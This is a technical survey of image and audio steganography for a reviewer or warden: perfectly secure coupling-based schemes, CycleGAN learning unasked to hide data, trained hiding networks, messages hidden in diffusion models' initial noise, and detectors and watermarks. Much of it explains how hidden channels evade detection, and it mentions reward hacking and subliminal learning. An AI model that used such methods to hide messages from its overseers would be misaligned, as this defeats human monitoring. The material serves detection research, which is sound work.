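The sender always chooses a dark pixel to send a 0. To send a 1, the sender chooses dark 40% of the time and light 60% of the time. Dark still occurs 70% of the time overall, so the warden sees nothing unusual. A receiver who sees light knows that the bit is 1, and one who sees dark knows only that 0 is more likely. The pixel conveys about 0.4 bits on average.

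The sender could also ignore the message and choose dark 70% of the time. That would be a coupling too, and just as secure, but the receiver would learn nothing. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the two main theorems of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. A scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and among perfectly secure schemes the most efficient ones come from a *minimum entropy coupling*, the table whose joint outcomes are least random. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) gives the reason in one formula:

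information conveyed = entropy of message + entropy of output − joint entropy

The first two terms are fixed, so lowering the joint entropy raises the information conveyed. The practical method, iMEC, repeats this over many choices until the receiver can work out the whole message.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the approach on text, images and audio. The image test used Image Transformer, which generates a picture piece by piece, and the audio test used WaveRNN, which generates sound one sample at a time. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) describes the performance with WaveRNN and the text generator GPT-2 as strong.

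The method has practical drawbacks. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that finding the exact minimum is computationally hard and that approximations lose some capacity. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), iMEC preserves the original distribution but sometimes delivers wrong bits, and it is slow when the generator has many options at each step. These problems make the method less useful to a sender, but they do not give the warden anything to detect.

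### What "perfectly secure" assumes

A proof of perfect security compares outputs that carry a hidden message with ordinary outputs from one particular generator. The sender must use that generator's exact probabilities, and the guarantee weakens if rounding errors or a software change alter them. The sender and receiver must also already share a secret key, and the encrypted message must look completely random. When a short key protects a long message, the guarantee is the kind that Hopper and colleagues defined, and it is only as strong as the encryption.

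The comparison also has to match what the sender normally does. Generated pictures of dogs may be indistinguishable from others of the same kind, but they would look odd from an account that otherwise posts photographs of office furniture. Hopper and colleagues make the probability of each output depend on everything sent before it, which covers such patterns in theory. Practical proofs usually cover less; Bauer and colleagues, for instance, exclude wardens who study the subjects of posts or the behaviour of users.

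### The cost of surviving compression

A message must also survive changes to the file, such as compression or resizing, to reach the receiver intact. This ability is called *robustness*. Increasing it tends to mean hiding less data or making the message easier to detect.

A sender can make a hidden message more robust by repeating it. Suppose compression flips each hidden bit independently with a probability of 10%. If the sender stores every bit five times and the receiver takes the majority value, the error rate falls to about 0.9%, but the payload falls to a fifth. Encrypting each copy separately can keep the repetition from creating a visible pattern. Better error-correcting codes need less redundancy, but they still reduce the payload.

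A sender can instead make the hidden signal stronger. In the counting example, doubling the difference between q and p makes each payload pixel easier to read but roughly quadruples the divergence. *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a message is hidden in a diffusion model's initial noise, adjusting a given encoding method to make the message easier to recover also makes the noise less like ordinary noise. A sender who accepts a smaller payload can avoid this by adding error correction, which doesn't have to change the distribution. Bauer and colleagues take that approach and aim for small payloads that survive common changes.

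Hopper and colleagues prove that no hiding scheme can be robust unless there is a limit on how much the warden may alter the file. Bauer and colleagues give the extreme example of shrinking the picture to a single pixel.

### What this means for a reviewer

If outputs with hidden data (stego outputs) and ordinary outputs (covers) have exactly the same distribution, any detector flags both at the same rate. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches 1% of stego outputs, and its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Neither more training data nor pooling a million images helps, because there is no difference to detect. A reviewer would have to rely on evidence outside the files, such as the sender's software or a leaked key, or alter every file before release to disrupt any hidden data.

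## How do neural networks learn to hide data, even unasked?

People designed the hiding methods described so far, but a neural network can also learn to hide data during training. In the best-documented case, nobody had asked it to.

### CycleGAN

CycleGAN, introduced in 2017, converts one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. It is a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network, the *generator*, makes images and another, the *discriminator*, tries to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator accepts as real. CycleGAN trains on a collection of each kind of picture and doesn't need matched pairs.

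Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. The discriminators alone would accept any realistic map, even one of the wrong town. CycleGAN therefore adds a *cycle-consistency loss*, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

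loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the double bars stand for the size of the difference between two images. The first term is small only if G can rebuild the photograph from the map that F produced. This was meant to force F to place the roads and buildings correctly.

A street map cannot visibly hold all the detail of an aerial photograph. It shows a building as the same plain shape whether the roof is red or white, and it leaves out most trees. Many photographs therefore match the same map, and nobody could tell which is the right one from what the map shows. The loss still penalises every wrong roof colour and missing tree.

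Chu and colleagues gave F a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the resulting map, but G rebuilt the dots precisely from that map. This happened with nearly every photograph, and with other sets of pictures. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank.

They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. The change had almost reached its maximum when the noise was 3/256, about three brightness steps. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little damage, so most of the information was in the faint, fine pattern rather than the visible map.

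In another test, the researchers edited a tree onto a lawn in the photograph. The map changed far beyond the tree's location. When they combined the changes for two trees in different places, G drew both trees. Adding one of these changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree. A pattern's meaning therefore depends on the rest of the picture, so a reviewer could not rely on a list of patterns and their meanings.

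### Training as an adversarial attack

The signal in the map resembles an adversarial perturbation. Chu and colleagues showed that a faint change to almost any map could make G produce any aerial photograph they chose. They calculated the change by adjusting the map's pixels step by step to reduce the difference between G's output and the photograph. The first term of the cycle-consistency loss measures the same kind of difference, but training reduces it by adjusting the networks.

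They therefore interpret training as a continual adversarial attack by F on G. In an ordinary attack the target model stays fixed, but here training also adjusts G to reduce the same loss, which makes G more responsive to faint signals. Consistent with this, the change needed to control G's output shrank as training went on. An outsider can exploit the same sensitivity to make G produce a chosen picture.

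### Attempts to prevent it

Adding noise to the generated image before the second network reads it makes a faint signal unreliable. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tried this during training. They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which is given an original picture and its reconstruction and has to guess which is real.

To estimate how much the networks were hiding, the researchers replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This erases faint signals but keeps the visible map. They then measured how much the reconstruction error rose. A large rise means the reconstruction relied on hidden information.

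| Training method | Rise in error, video game scenes | Rise in error, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| With the guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 |

Both methods reduced the hiding but did not eliminate it. The version with the guess discriminator still tended to hide road markings, for example. Bashkirova and colleagues also report the effect in two other translation models, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle-consistency loss. The evidence is fairly clear for both models on aerial photographs, where the error rose by about 20, but weak on game scenes, where the rises were smaller than their spread.

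CycleGAN showed signs of hiding data even when the two kinds of picture contained about the same amount of detail. When it turned one animated actor into another, its reconstructions were again very sensitive to noise. A lack of room in the visible picture encourages hiding but doesn't seem to be necessary for it.

The effect can also spoil the visible image. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images for training software that finds nuclei. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, but the second network rebuilt almost the whole drawing from it. The discriminator was unlikely to reject the image, because a microscope image with few nuclei still looks real.

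Utz and colleagues removed the finest half of the detail from each image before the second network read it. Software trained on the resulting data scored 5.4 percentage points higher on F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed nuclei and false detections. The images still didn't always match the original drawings, but the rebuilt drawings now matched the nuclei a person could see.

Another approach is to provide a separate place for the extra information. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) passes the information between the two generators internally and adds noise to the image, so that a copy hidden in the pixels is of little use. The method is meant to stop the model from adding false details, such as place names on maps or tumours in brain scans.

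### When hiding can emerge

The CycleGAN case suggests that a network may learn to hide data unasked when three conditions hold: the training rewards information that a second network can recover from the image, it adjusts both networks together so that they can develop a shared code, and nothing in it can effectively penalise signals too faint to see. CycleGAN's discriminators might have penalised these signals, but Bashkirova and colleagues point out that a discriminator is never given a real and a generated version of the same scene, which makes faint additions hard to recognise.

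Joint training may not be necessary, since Chu and colleagues could also calculate signals for a fixed G. But it makes G respond to fainter signals.

Some image translators are still trained with a cycle-consistency loss, which creates an incentive to hide information. *CycleDiff* (2025) uses this loss to train a diffusion-based translator, and *Dual-Modal Autofluorescence Microscopy for CycleGAN-Based H&E-like Image Generation in Liver Tissue* uses it, through CycleGAN, to imitate stained tissue slides. The use of this loss doesn't prove that either system hides information.

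As with the language models that Motwani and colleagues discuss, none of this requires an intention to deceive. The training program repeatedly adjusts the networks' weights to reduce the total loss. Visible marks on the map increase the discriminator's part of the loss and faint ones mostly don't, so the faint ones remain. This would happen even if nobody ever looked at the maps. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, place CycleGAN among systems that met their stated objective but not their designers' purpose. The result can still mislead people, because a developer who saw only the accurate reconstructions would think the maps were better than they were.

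Newer examples are hard to find. Dharna and colleagues still use the 2017 experiment, and no clear case of a network hiding data unasked in images or audio seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Some recent findings are partly similar. For example, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes image generators that learned to produce unrealistic details because automated scoring models rated them highly, but those details are visible and carry no message.

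In *subliminal learning*, a language model with a preference, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquires the preference. People can't see the signal in the numbers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that when an image generator used the second model to interpret prompts, it drew the favoured animal more often, although preferences for a colour or style did not carry over. The hidden signal was in the numbers, not in any image. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of retraining a model by adjusting a small number of added weights.

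### Networks trained to hide data

Other researchers have trained networks to hide data on purpose. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder combines an image with a message and a decoder reads the message from the result. Training penalises decoding errors and changes to the image, and often adds a discriminator to keep the output close to ordinary images. CycleGAN's two generators learned similar roles without being explicitly trained for them.

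Shumeet Baluja of Google published an early version in 2017. His encoder hides a full-colour picture inside another of the same size, and training minimises

loss = ‖c − c′‖ + β‖s − s′‖

where c is the cover, c′ the stego image, s the secret picture and s′ the picture that the decoder recovers. A larger β gives a clearer secret but changes the cover more. Later designs added further terms:

| Network | Main terms in the loss | Typical payload |
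|---|---|---|
| Baluja (2017) | Change to the cover; error in the recovered picture | A picture of the same size, nominally 24 bits per pixel |
| HiDDeN (2018) | Change to the cover; errors in the message; how easily a discriminator spots the result | About 0.2 bits per pixel, or 30 bits in 128 by 128 pixels when the message must survive distortion |
| SteganoGAN (2019) | The same three kinds of term | Up to 4.4 bits per pixel |
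| HiNet (2021) | Change to the cover; error in the recovered picture; change to the cover's coarse detail | A picture of the same size, nominally 24 bits per pixel |

HiDDeN placed simulated distortions, such as blurring, cropping and an approximation of JPEG compression, between the encoder and the decoder, so the encoder had to learn signals that survive them. Bashkirova and colleagues did something similar to discourage hiding in CycleGAN, so noise that is too weak or too predictable might teach a network to hide data more robustly instead of stopping it. With the distortions, HiDDeN hid 30 bits in 128 by 128 pixels, or about 0.002 bits per pixel, roughly a hundredth of what it hid without them.

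HiNet is an *invertible network*, meaning each of its steps can run backwards. The same weights hide the picture in one direction and recover it in the other. HiNet first separates an image into coarse and fine detail, and the third term of its loss pushes the hidden picture into the fine detail.

The figure of 24 bits per pixel overstates how much data HiNet hides, because the receiver gets only an approximation of the secret image. HiNet's stego images have a PSNR of about 46 decibels relative to their covers. By the formula of Petrov and colleagues, an image that close to its cover can carry only about 7 bits per pixel. HiNet therefore could not hide 24 bits of random data in each pixel, but photographs are predictable enough that a good likeness needs far less information.

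*Style as Cover* (2026) proposes redrawing the cover image in a different artistic style while hiding a picture in it, because anyone with the original cover can compare it with the image that carries the hidden picture.

### Reading another network's secrets

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Secrets Are Showing* that a decoder from one hiding network can often reveal a picture hidden by another. They collected 83,050 stego images, 7,550 from each of 11 networks, including HiNet and Baluja's. They then trained a copy of HiNet in the normal way, without using the other ten networks or their output, and applied its decoder to those networks' images. The recovered pictures were distorted and mixed with traces of the cover, but people could often recognise a cat, a face or the word "STOP".

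To measure this, Liu and colleagues gave each recovered picture to DINOv3, an image-recognition model, and had it search for the original secret among all the secrets in that test. The reported percentages imply 2,500 secrets for photographs from COCO and 5,000 for photographs from ImageNet, two standard image collections. A random guess would therefore be right 0.04% of the time for COCO and 0.02% for ImageNet.

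The researchers also trained two modified decoders, one on covers with stronger textures and secrets with weaker ones, and the other with a heavier penalty on changes to the cover's coarse detail. The table shows how often the right secret came first in the COCO test.

| Network that hid the picture | Ordinary decoder | Modified textures | Modified textures and heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
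| Ectformer | 64.6% | 74.5% | 27.8% |
| URSMamba | 35.2% | 23.2% | 96.6% |
| EFCA-DIH | 31.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% |
| UDH | 23.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| LiDiNet | 8.2% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| StegMamba | 6.7% | 3.9% | 29.9% |
| StegTransX | 5.1% | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| StegFlow | 3.4% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| StegFormer | 0.7% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
| Baluja | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The ImageNet results were similar, even though the gallery was twice as large. No decoder was best against every network, so a reviewer would want to try several. Baluja's network altered its covers most, with a PSNR of about 37 decibels, but its secrets were the hardest to identify, so a smaller change to the cover doesn't reliably protect the secret.

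The method also worked on sketches, logos and cartoons. With the first modified decoder, the right logo ranked first more than half the time for seven of the 11 networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that pictures of a single clear subject are easier to recognise. The galleries in these tests also appear to have been smaller, at about 1,000 pictures, which makes it easier for the right picture to rank first. When a network had hidden two pictures in one cover, the decoder revealed only one of them.

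AIRPNet is a system that repairs private photographs while they remain hidden inside other pictures. In the COCO test, the decoders identified between 17% and 45% of these hidden photographs, so hiding a picture this way protects its content poorly.

Some other networks' decoders, like HiNet's, also work on images from different networks. Liu and colleagues tried decoders from all the networks, and the average success rate ranged from 0.6% for Baluja's to 35.7% for StegTransX's. They found that most of the networks hide pictures in medium and fine detail, and that stego images from different networks activate many of the same parts of HiNet's decoder. This suggests that separately trained networks learn similar ways to hide pictures, although the exact mechanism is still unknown.

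A defender can use this without any examples from the sender's system. A recognisable second picture is also more informative than a detector's score, because the reviewer can see what the sender hid. But Liu and colleagues tested only images they knew contained secrets, so their results don't give a false alarm rate. Finding nothing is weak evidence that an image is clean, since the best decoder identified only about 14% of StegFormer's secrets.

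Liu and colleagues tested only hidden pictures, so their result may not extend to hidden bits. A picture remains recognisable even when the decoder gets most of the details wrong. The pictures they recovered had an average PSNR of only about 9 to 18 decibels, which is very poor. If hidden bits are encrypted, a reviewer without the key can't even tell whether an extraction succeeded. Two networks that hide bits might also use opposite patterns for a 1, because bits have no outlines or shapes to make the networks' codes similar.

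A sender could compress a secret picture, encrypt it and hide the resulting bits. The decoder would then not show a recognisable picture, but the random-looking bits would have to fit within the network's much smaller capacity for exact data.

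## Can a message be put into an image while it is being generated?

A sender who controls an image generator can encode the message in the initial noise, and the generator then makes a picture from that noise in the usual way. Researchers call this *generative steganography*. A reviewer has no original image to compare the picture with.

### Choosing the initial noise

A diffusion model starts from noise made of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The early Stable Diffusion models use 16,384 of these numbers for a 512 by 512 pixel image. Each number is equally likely to be negative or positive, and *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (2026) uses the sign to store one bit in each. The sender draws a number from the negative half of the curve for a 0 and from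 the positive half for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 0, 1 might become 0.41, −1.30, −0.22 and 0.95.

A well-encrypted payload looks like a series of coin tosses, so the numbers still follow the normal distribution. At one bit per number, the picture can hold 16,384 bits, or 2,048 bytes. Least-significant-bit replacement could store 48 times as much in a picture of the same size, but it alters the finished pixels.

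*Diffusion-Stego* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes how pictures go wrong when the numbers stray too far from the normal distribution. If their mean is too high, the picture turns white, and if it is too low, the picture turns dark. With the wrong variance, the model may leave noise in the picture or oversimplify it. The numbers also have to be independent of each other.

Kim and colleagues offer the sign method described above and two others whose messages are easier for the receiver to read. One writes every 1 as +1 and every 0 as −1. The other writes every 0 as 0 and every 1 as either √2 or −√2. Both keep the noise's mean at 0 and its variance at 1, so the pictures look good, but ordinary noise doesn't repeat the same two or three values thousands of times.

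Repetition can leave a trace even when the sender changes only the signs. If a sender stores every bit six times by giving six numbers the same sign, the count of positive numbers is always a multiple of six. Bauer and colleagues avoid this by first drawing ordinary noise from the shared key. They then keep a number's sign to store a 1 and flip it to store a 0, so repeated bits don't produce repeated signs.

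Some systems hide a whole picture. CRoSS, for example, runs the generation process backwards to turn the secret picture into noise under one prompt, then generates a different picture from that noise under another. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *No Prompt, No Leaks* that a vague prompt such as "a tree" produced obvious flaws. When they added a reference image for guidance, parts of the secret picture showed through. A careful reviewer might notice such faults without software.

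### Recovering the noise

The receiver uses *inversion*, which runs the diffusion model backwards to estimate the initial noise. This works because many generators can run without adding randomness after the start, so the same noise, prompt and settings produce the same picture. The receiver converts the picture back into the model's compressed form, reverses the denoising steps one at a time, and reads the message from the estimated noise.

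The estimate is never exact, for several reasons:

- To reverse a step, the program needs the model's noise estimate for a state it hasn't reached yet. It usually substitutes the estimate for the state it has, and the small errors build up over the steps.
- Saving the picture rounds every colour value to a whole number.
- In a latent diffusion model, the network that compresses the picture doesn't perfectly undo the one that expanded it.
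- The receiver may not know the exact prompt. Cai and colleagues note that even small changes to it can push the inversion off course.

Errors are most likely to change the sign of numbers close to zero. Bauer and colleagues point out that an error is more likely to turn 0.02 into −0.01 than 3.0 into −3.2. Their receiver therefore gives more weight to numbers further from zero when the copies of a bit disagree.

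Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography*, compared a model that works directly on pixels with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on compressed pictures. At one bit per number, the receiver read 99.99% of the bits correctly with the pixel model and 97.83% with Stable Diffusion. When the researchers distorted the pictures, for instance with JPEG compression, accuracy with the pixel model fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, but stayed much higher with Stable Diffusion. The researchers think Stable Diffusion's compression network filters out some of the distortion.

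### How much data gets through

A sender can store more than one bit in each number by dividing the bell curve into finer sections, but the receiver then makes more mistakes. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) gives a formula for how much survives after ideal error correction:

usable share = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

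Here p is the chance that the receiver reads a bit wrongly. Applying the formula to Xu and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion gives these estimates for one picture:

| Bits stored per number | Bits read correctly | Raw payload in bits | Usable payload in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.83% | 16,384 | about 13,900 |
| 2 | 89.84% | 32,768 | about 17,200 |
| 4 | 69.73% | 65,536 | about 7,600 |
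| 8 | 59.67% | 131,072 | about 3,600 |

The last column is rough because it is calculated as if every bit were equally likely to fail. Still, going from two bits to eight quadruples the raw payload but probably reduces the useful payload.

Practical systems deliver less. Bauer and colleagues argue that the share of correct bits is misleading, because a single wrong bit can make an encrypted message useless, so they count only messages that arrive complete. Their best settings gave 2,087 bits per picture, or about 260 characters of plain text, and in a later test 91.5% of messages survived saving as PNG. After JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting, the receiver read 98.9% of the bits correctly but recovered only 40% of the messages. The errors must cluster in some of the pictures, because almost no message would have survived if they had been spread evenly.

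*DTAMS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger capacity, 12 bits per pixel with more than 99.2% accuracy, from hiding data in several intermediate steps of the denoising. This figure probably doesn't measure how many new bits a receiver can learn from the picture. At that rate, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels would hold 786,432 bits. But the model represents the picture with only 4,096 numbers before expanding it into pixels, so each number would have to carry 192 bits, six times what a standard 32-bit number can store. The paper also reports about 98% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 70, although a JPEG of a picture that size is normally far too small to hold so much independent data. Xu and colleagues make a related complaint about two older methods, whose designers calculated capacity from 32-bit numbers even though the saved picture has 8-bit colour values.

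### Why security depends on the noise

Zhu and colleagues proved that hiding a message in the noise is exactly as detectable in the picture as in the noise itself:

D(covers ‖ stego images) = D(ordinary noise ‖ noise with a message)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Cachin's measure of security. The theorem assumes the generator is deterministic and invertible, so each array of noise produces one picture and each picture comes from one array.

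Imagine a tiny generator with only two possible arrays, A and B. A always produces a dog and B always produces a cat. Ordinary users get each array half of the time, but one hiding method uses A 60% of the time. Its pictures are then 60% dogs, and the divergence is the same whether the warden counts arrays or animals:

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits

Hiding a message in the noise used to generate images changes the distribution of the images, even if each one looks normal, unless the method preserves the noise distribution exactly. In that case, there is nothing to detect.

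Real generators meet the assumptions only approximately. Rounding can lose information by making two slightly different arrays produce the same picture. If A and B both produced a dog, the warden could learn nothing from the pictures. Such losses can reduce the divergence but never increase it, so a sender who preserves the noise distribution is safe even if the generator isn't invertible. A warden who wants to catch careless senders, however, needs inversion to work reasonably well. The warden also has to know the generator, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

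The theorem explains why tests on finished pictures can give false reassurance. Xu and colleagues let the noise depart from the normal distribution to make the message easier to read. Detectors that examined the Stable Diffusion pictures did little better than chance, with error rates of about 46% to 48% at one bit per number. Yet the researchers estimate the divergence at 0.039 natural units (nats) per number, which adds up to more than 900 bits over 16,384 independent numbers. A warden who could recover the noise perfectly would catch almost every such picture. Inversion errors would hide part of this difference, but other methods that alter the noise have proved easy to detect after inversion.

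### A detector that examines the noise

Zhu and colleagues built a detector called NS-DSer that inverts each picture without a prompt and checks whether the recovered noise looks normal. It calculates five statistics:

- the mean;
- the variance;
- the skewness, which shows whether the distribution leans to one side;
- the kurtosis, which shows how much weight lies in extreme values;
- the interquartile range, the width of the middle half.

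It then applies a discrete cosine transform to the noise and calculates the same five figures again, because some methods hide data in the transformed noise. A simple classifier makes its decision from these ten figures.

Kim and colleagues' +1 and −1 method shows why this works. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while equal numbers of +1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1. Inversion blurs the two values into overlapping humps, but the difference is still clear with 16,384 numbers to examine.

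Zhu and colleagues trained the detector on 1,800 pairs of covers and stego images and tested it on 200 pairs. In their easiest scenario, the covers and stego images came from the same generator with the same range of settings. In the next, half of the covers were photographs. They then kept the photographs and varied the generator and its settings. The table shows the share of images that the detector classified correctly:

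| Hiding method | Same generator | Half the covers are photographs | Photographs and varied generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, +1 and −1 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.05% |
| Kim and colleagues, 0 and ±√2 | 99.78% | 99.73% | 98.18% |
| LDStega | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| GSD | 99.58% | 99.60% | 96.15% |
| CRoSS | 85.70% | 90.28% | 83.48% |
| Kim and colleagues, signs only | 52.21% | 62.42% | 59.50% |
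| Gaussian Shading | 50.95% | 62.27% | 59.45% |
| StegaDDPM | 50.05% | 62.83% | 59.57% |
| Hu and colleagues | 51.13% | 62.98% | 59.53% |

GSD hides data in a frequency representation of the initial noise, while LDStega and StegaDDPM use values from later in the denoising. Gaussian Shading is a watermarking method. Zhu and colleagues class the last four methods in the table as preserving the noise distribution. With a single generator, the detector did little better than chance on these methods.

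The scores of about 60% in the other columns don't show that it found messages, because every stego image came from a generator but half of the covers were photographs. A detector could score 75% by passing photographs and flagging everything else. When Zhu and colleagues first added photographs, three detectors that examine pixels scored between 70% and 74% on these four methods. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned to recognise generated images.

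In the hardest scenario, where the stego images came from a mixture of four methods, NS-DSer classified 86.26% of images correctly, compared with 75.80% for the best pixel-based detector. One of the four, Kim and colleagues' sign method, should be undetectable. If each method supplied a quarter of the stego images, even a perfect detector could have scored only 87.5%, so NS-DSer was close to the limit.

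Pixel-based detectors sometimes do better than those that examine the noise. With a single generator, one called UCNet caught CRoSS more often, with an accuracy of 93.65%. But it did no better than chance on GSD, so a reviewer would benefit from using both kinds of detector.

Bauer and colleagues independently confirmed that some methods can be detected from the noise. They sorted the recovered numbers into ten bins and trained a classifier on the counts. It perfectly separated ordinary pictures from those made with their version of Kim and colleagues' 0 and ±√2 method, but did no better than chance on pictures made with Bauer and colleagues' own method. None of the pixel-based detectors they tested could detect Kim and colleagues' pictures, but one of them, SiaStegNet, was over 90% accurate in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different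 training sets, which may explain the difference.

NS-DSer works without the sender's exact settings. It inverted every picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1, although many came from version 1.5 or a related model, and changing the number of inversion steps made little difference. But all three generators in the tests belong to the same family, so the results may not apply to newer designs. Inversion is also slow, taking Bauer and colleagues about 20 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, a million pictures would take one processor about 230 days.

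### A test based on length

A more specialised test found a weakness in the scheme by Hu and colleagues. Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, treated the initial noise as a vector, a single arrow in a space with 16,384 dimensions, and measured its length:

length = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₆₃₈₄²)

In ordinary noise, the squares of the 16,384 values average about 1, so the length is about √16,384 = 128. It varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

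Hu and colleagues' scheme writes each of 16,384 bits as +1 or −1 and mixes them with a secret rotation. Each resulting number is the sum of many small positive and negative terms, so by itself it looks like a draw from a normal distribution. But +1 and −1 both have a square of 1, and a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so every vector that carries a message has a length of exactly 128, the square root of 16,384.

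The warden sees only the recovered noise vectors, whose lengths all vary because of inversion errors. Levecque and colleagues generated a cover and a stego image from each of 20,000 prompts. The recovered vectors had an average length of 122.5 in both groups, but the variance of the lengths was 5.50 for covers and 4.91 for stego images, close to the difference of 0.5 that theory predicts. The test compares how likely a measured length is under each of the two distributions. For a batch of images, it multiplies the results.

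Detection error here means the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate at the best threshold, so 50% is guessing. More diffusion steps made the inversion more accurate and the test stronger:

| Pictures in the batch | Detection error, 20 steps | Detection error, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 30.0% |

The test worked about as well when the warden didn't know the prompts, but it still gives weak evidence against an individual sender. A hundred pictures could carry about 1.6 million bits (200 kilobytes) before error correction, and with 20 steps the warden would misjudge a batch of that size about a third of the time. The two variances imply an error rate of about 10% for a batch of 1,000, if the warden has measured both distributions accurately.

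The result also shows that Zhu and colleagues were wrong to class this scheme as preserving the noise distribution. Their detector examined pictures one at a time, but the difference was visible only with pooling. An error of 48.4% on a single picture corresponds to an accuracy of 51.6%, almost the same as the 51.13% they measured.

Giving the noise vectors the same spread of lengths as ordinary noise removes this signal.

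### Do accuracy and security conflict?

Kim and colleagues' methods are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' claim that making messages easier to read also makes them easier to detect. Replacing ordinary random numbers with +1 and −1 keeps every value away from zero, where errors are most likely, but also makes the noise easy to recognise.

Levecque and colleagues' correction, which matches the lengths, made the scheme harder to detect without reducing accuracy. The receiver read 97.53% of the bits correctly both before and after the correction. Xu and colleagues' comparison points the same way. In Stable Diffusion, Hu and colleagues' scheme delivered 97.58% of bits correctly, against 86.51% for a method that stores bits in the signs of ordinary noise. The sign method leaves many numbers close to zero, while the rotation in Hu and colleagues' scheme spreads each bit over many numbers, so every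 bit has the same margin for error.

These results don't strictly contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose claim is about adjustments to one encoder. They say that a better design could avoid the conflict. Their proof shows only that an adjustment changes the noise distribution. If that distribution wasn't already normal, the change could bring it closer to normal. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a reliable hidden channel must be detectable. The results also don't prove that the corrected scheme is secure, because Levecque and colleagues tested only the length of the noise, and some other property might still reveal that a message is hidden.

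### Watermarks in the same noise

Developers can also use the initial noise to label a generator's output. The table compares three noise-based watermarks with SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, which a neural network adds to the picture after generation.

| Watermark | What it encodes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Only that the picture carries the mark | Anyone with the secret pattern and a suitable model for inversion |
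| Gaussian Shading | 256 bits, such as a user's account number | Anyone with the key and a suitable model |
| Pseudorandom-code watermark | The mark alone, or a message of several hundred bits | Anyone with the key and a suitable model |
| SynthID for images | That a Google system, or a partner's, made the picture | Google, and users of its checking tools |

Tree-Ring writes a pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of the initial noise. To check a picture, the developer runs the generation process in reverse to estimate that noise, then measures how closely its frequencies match the pattern. The mark survives many kinds of editing, but it changes the noise distribution and affects the pictures the model produces.

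Gaussian Shading encrypts its 256 bits and uses 64 copies of each to choose the signs of the noise values. The noise in any single picture looks ordinary, so Zhu and colleagues' detector couldn't find the mark. But if the developer reuses the same encrypted pattern, all of a user's pictures have the same signs in the same places, and someone who inverts many of them could notice this.

Gunn, Zhao and Song designed the pseudorandom-code watermark in 2024 to avoid that problem. It gives every picture a different pattern of signs. The key defines many small groups of positions in which the number of positive signs is nearly always even. In ordinary noise, the number is even only half the time. Suppose each group has three positions and inversion gets 10% of the signs wrong. The number will still be even in (1 + 0.8³)/2, or about 76%, of the groups. With thousands of groups, the developer can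 easily tell 76% from 50%. Nobody knows a practical way to find the groups without the key, even with many pictures to study. The designers reported that they could reliably store 512 bits, or up to 2,500 if nobody tried to remove the mark.

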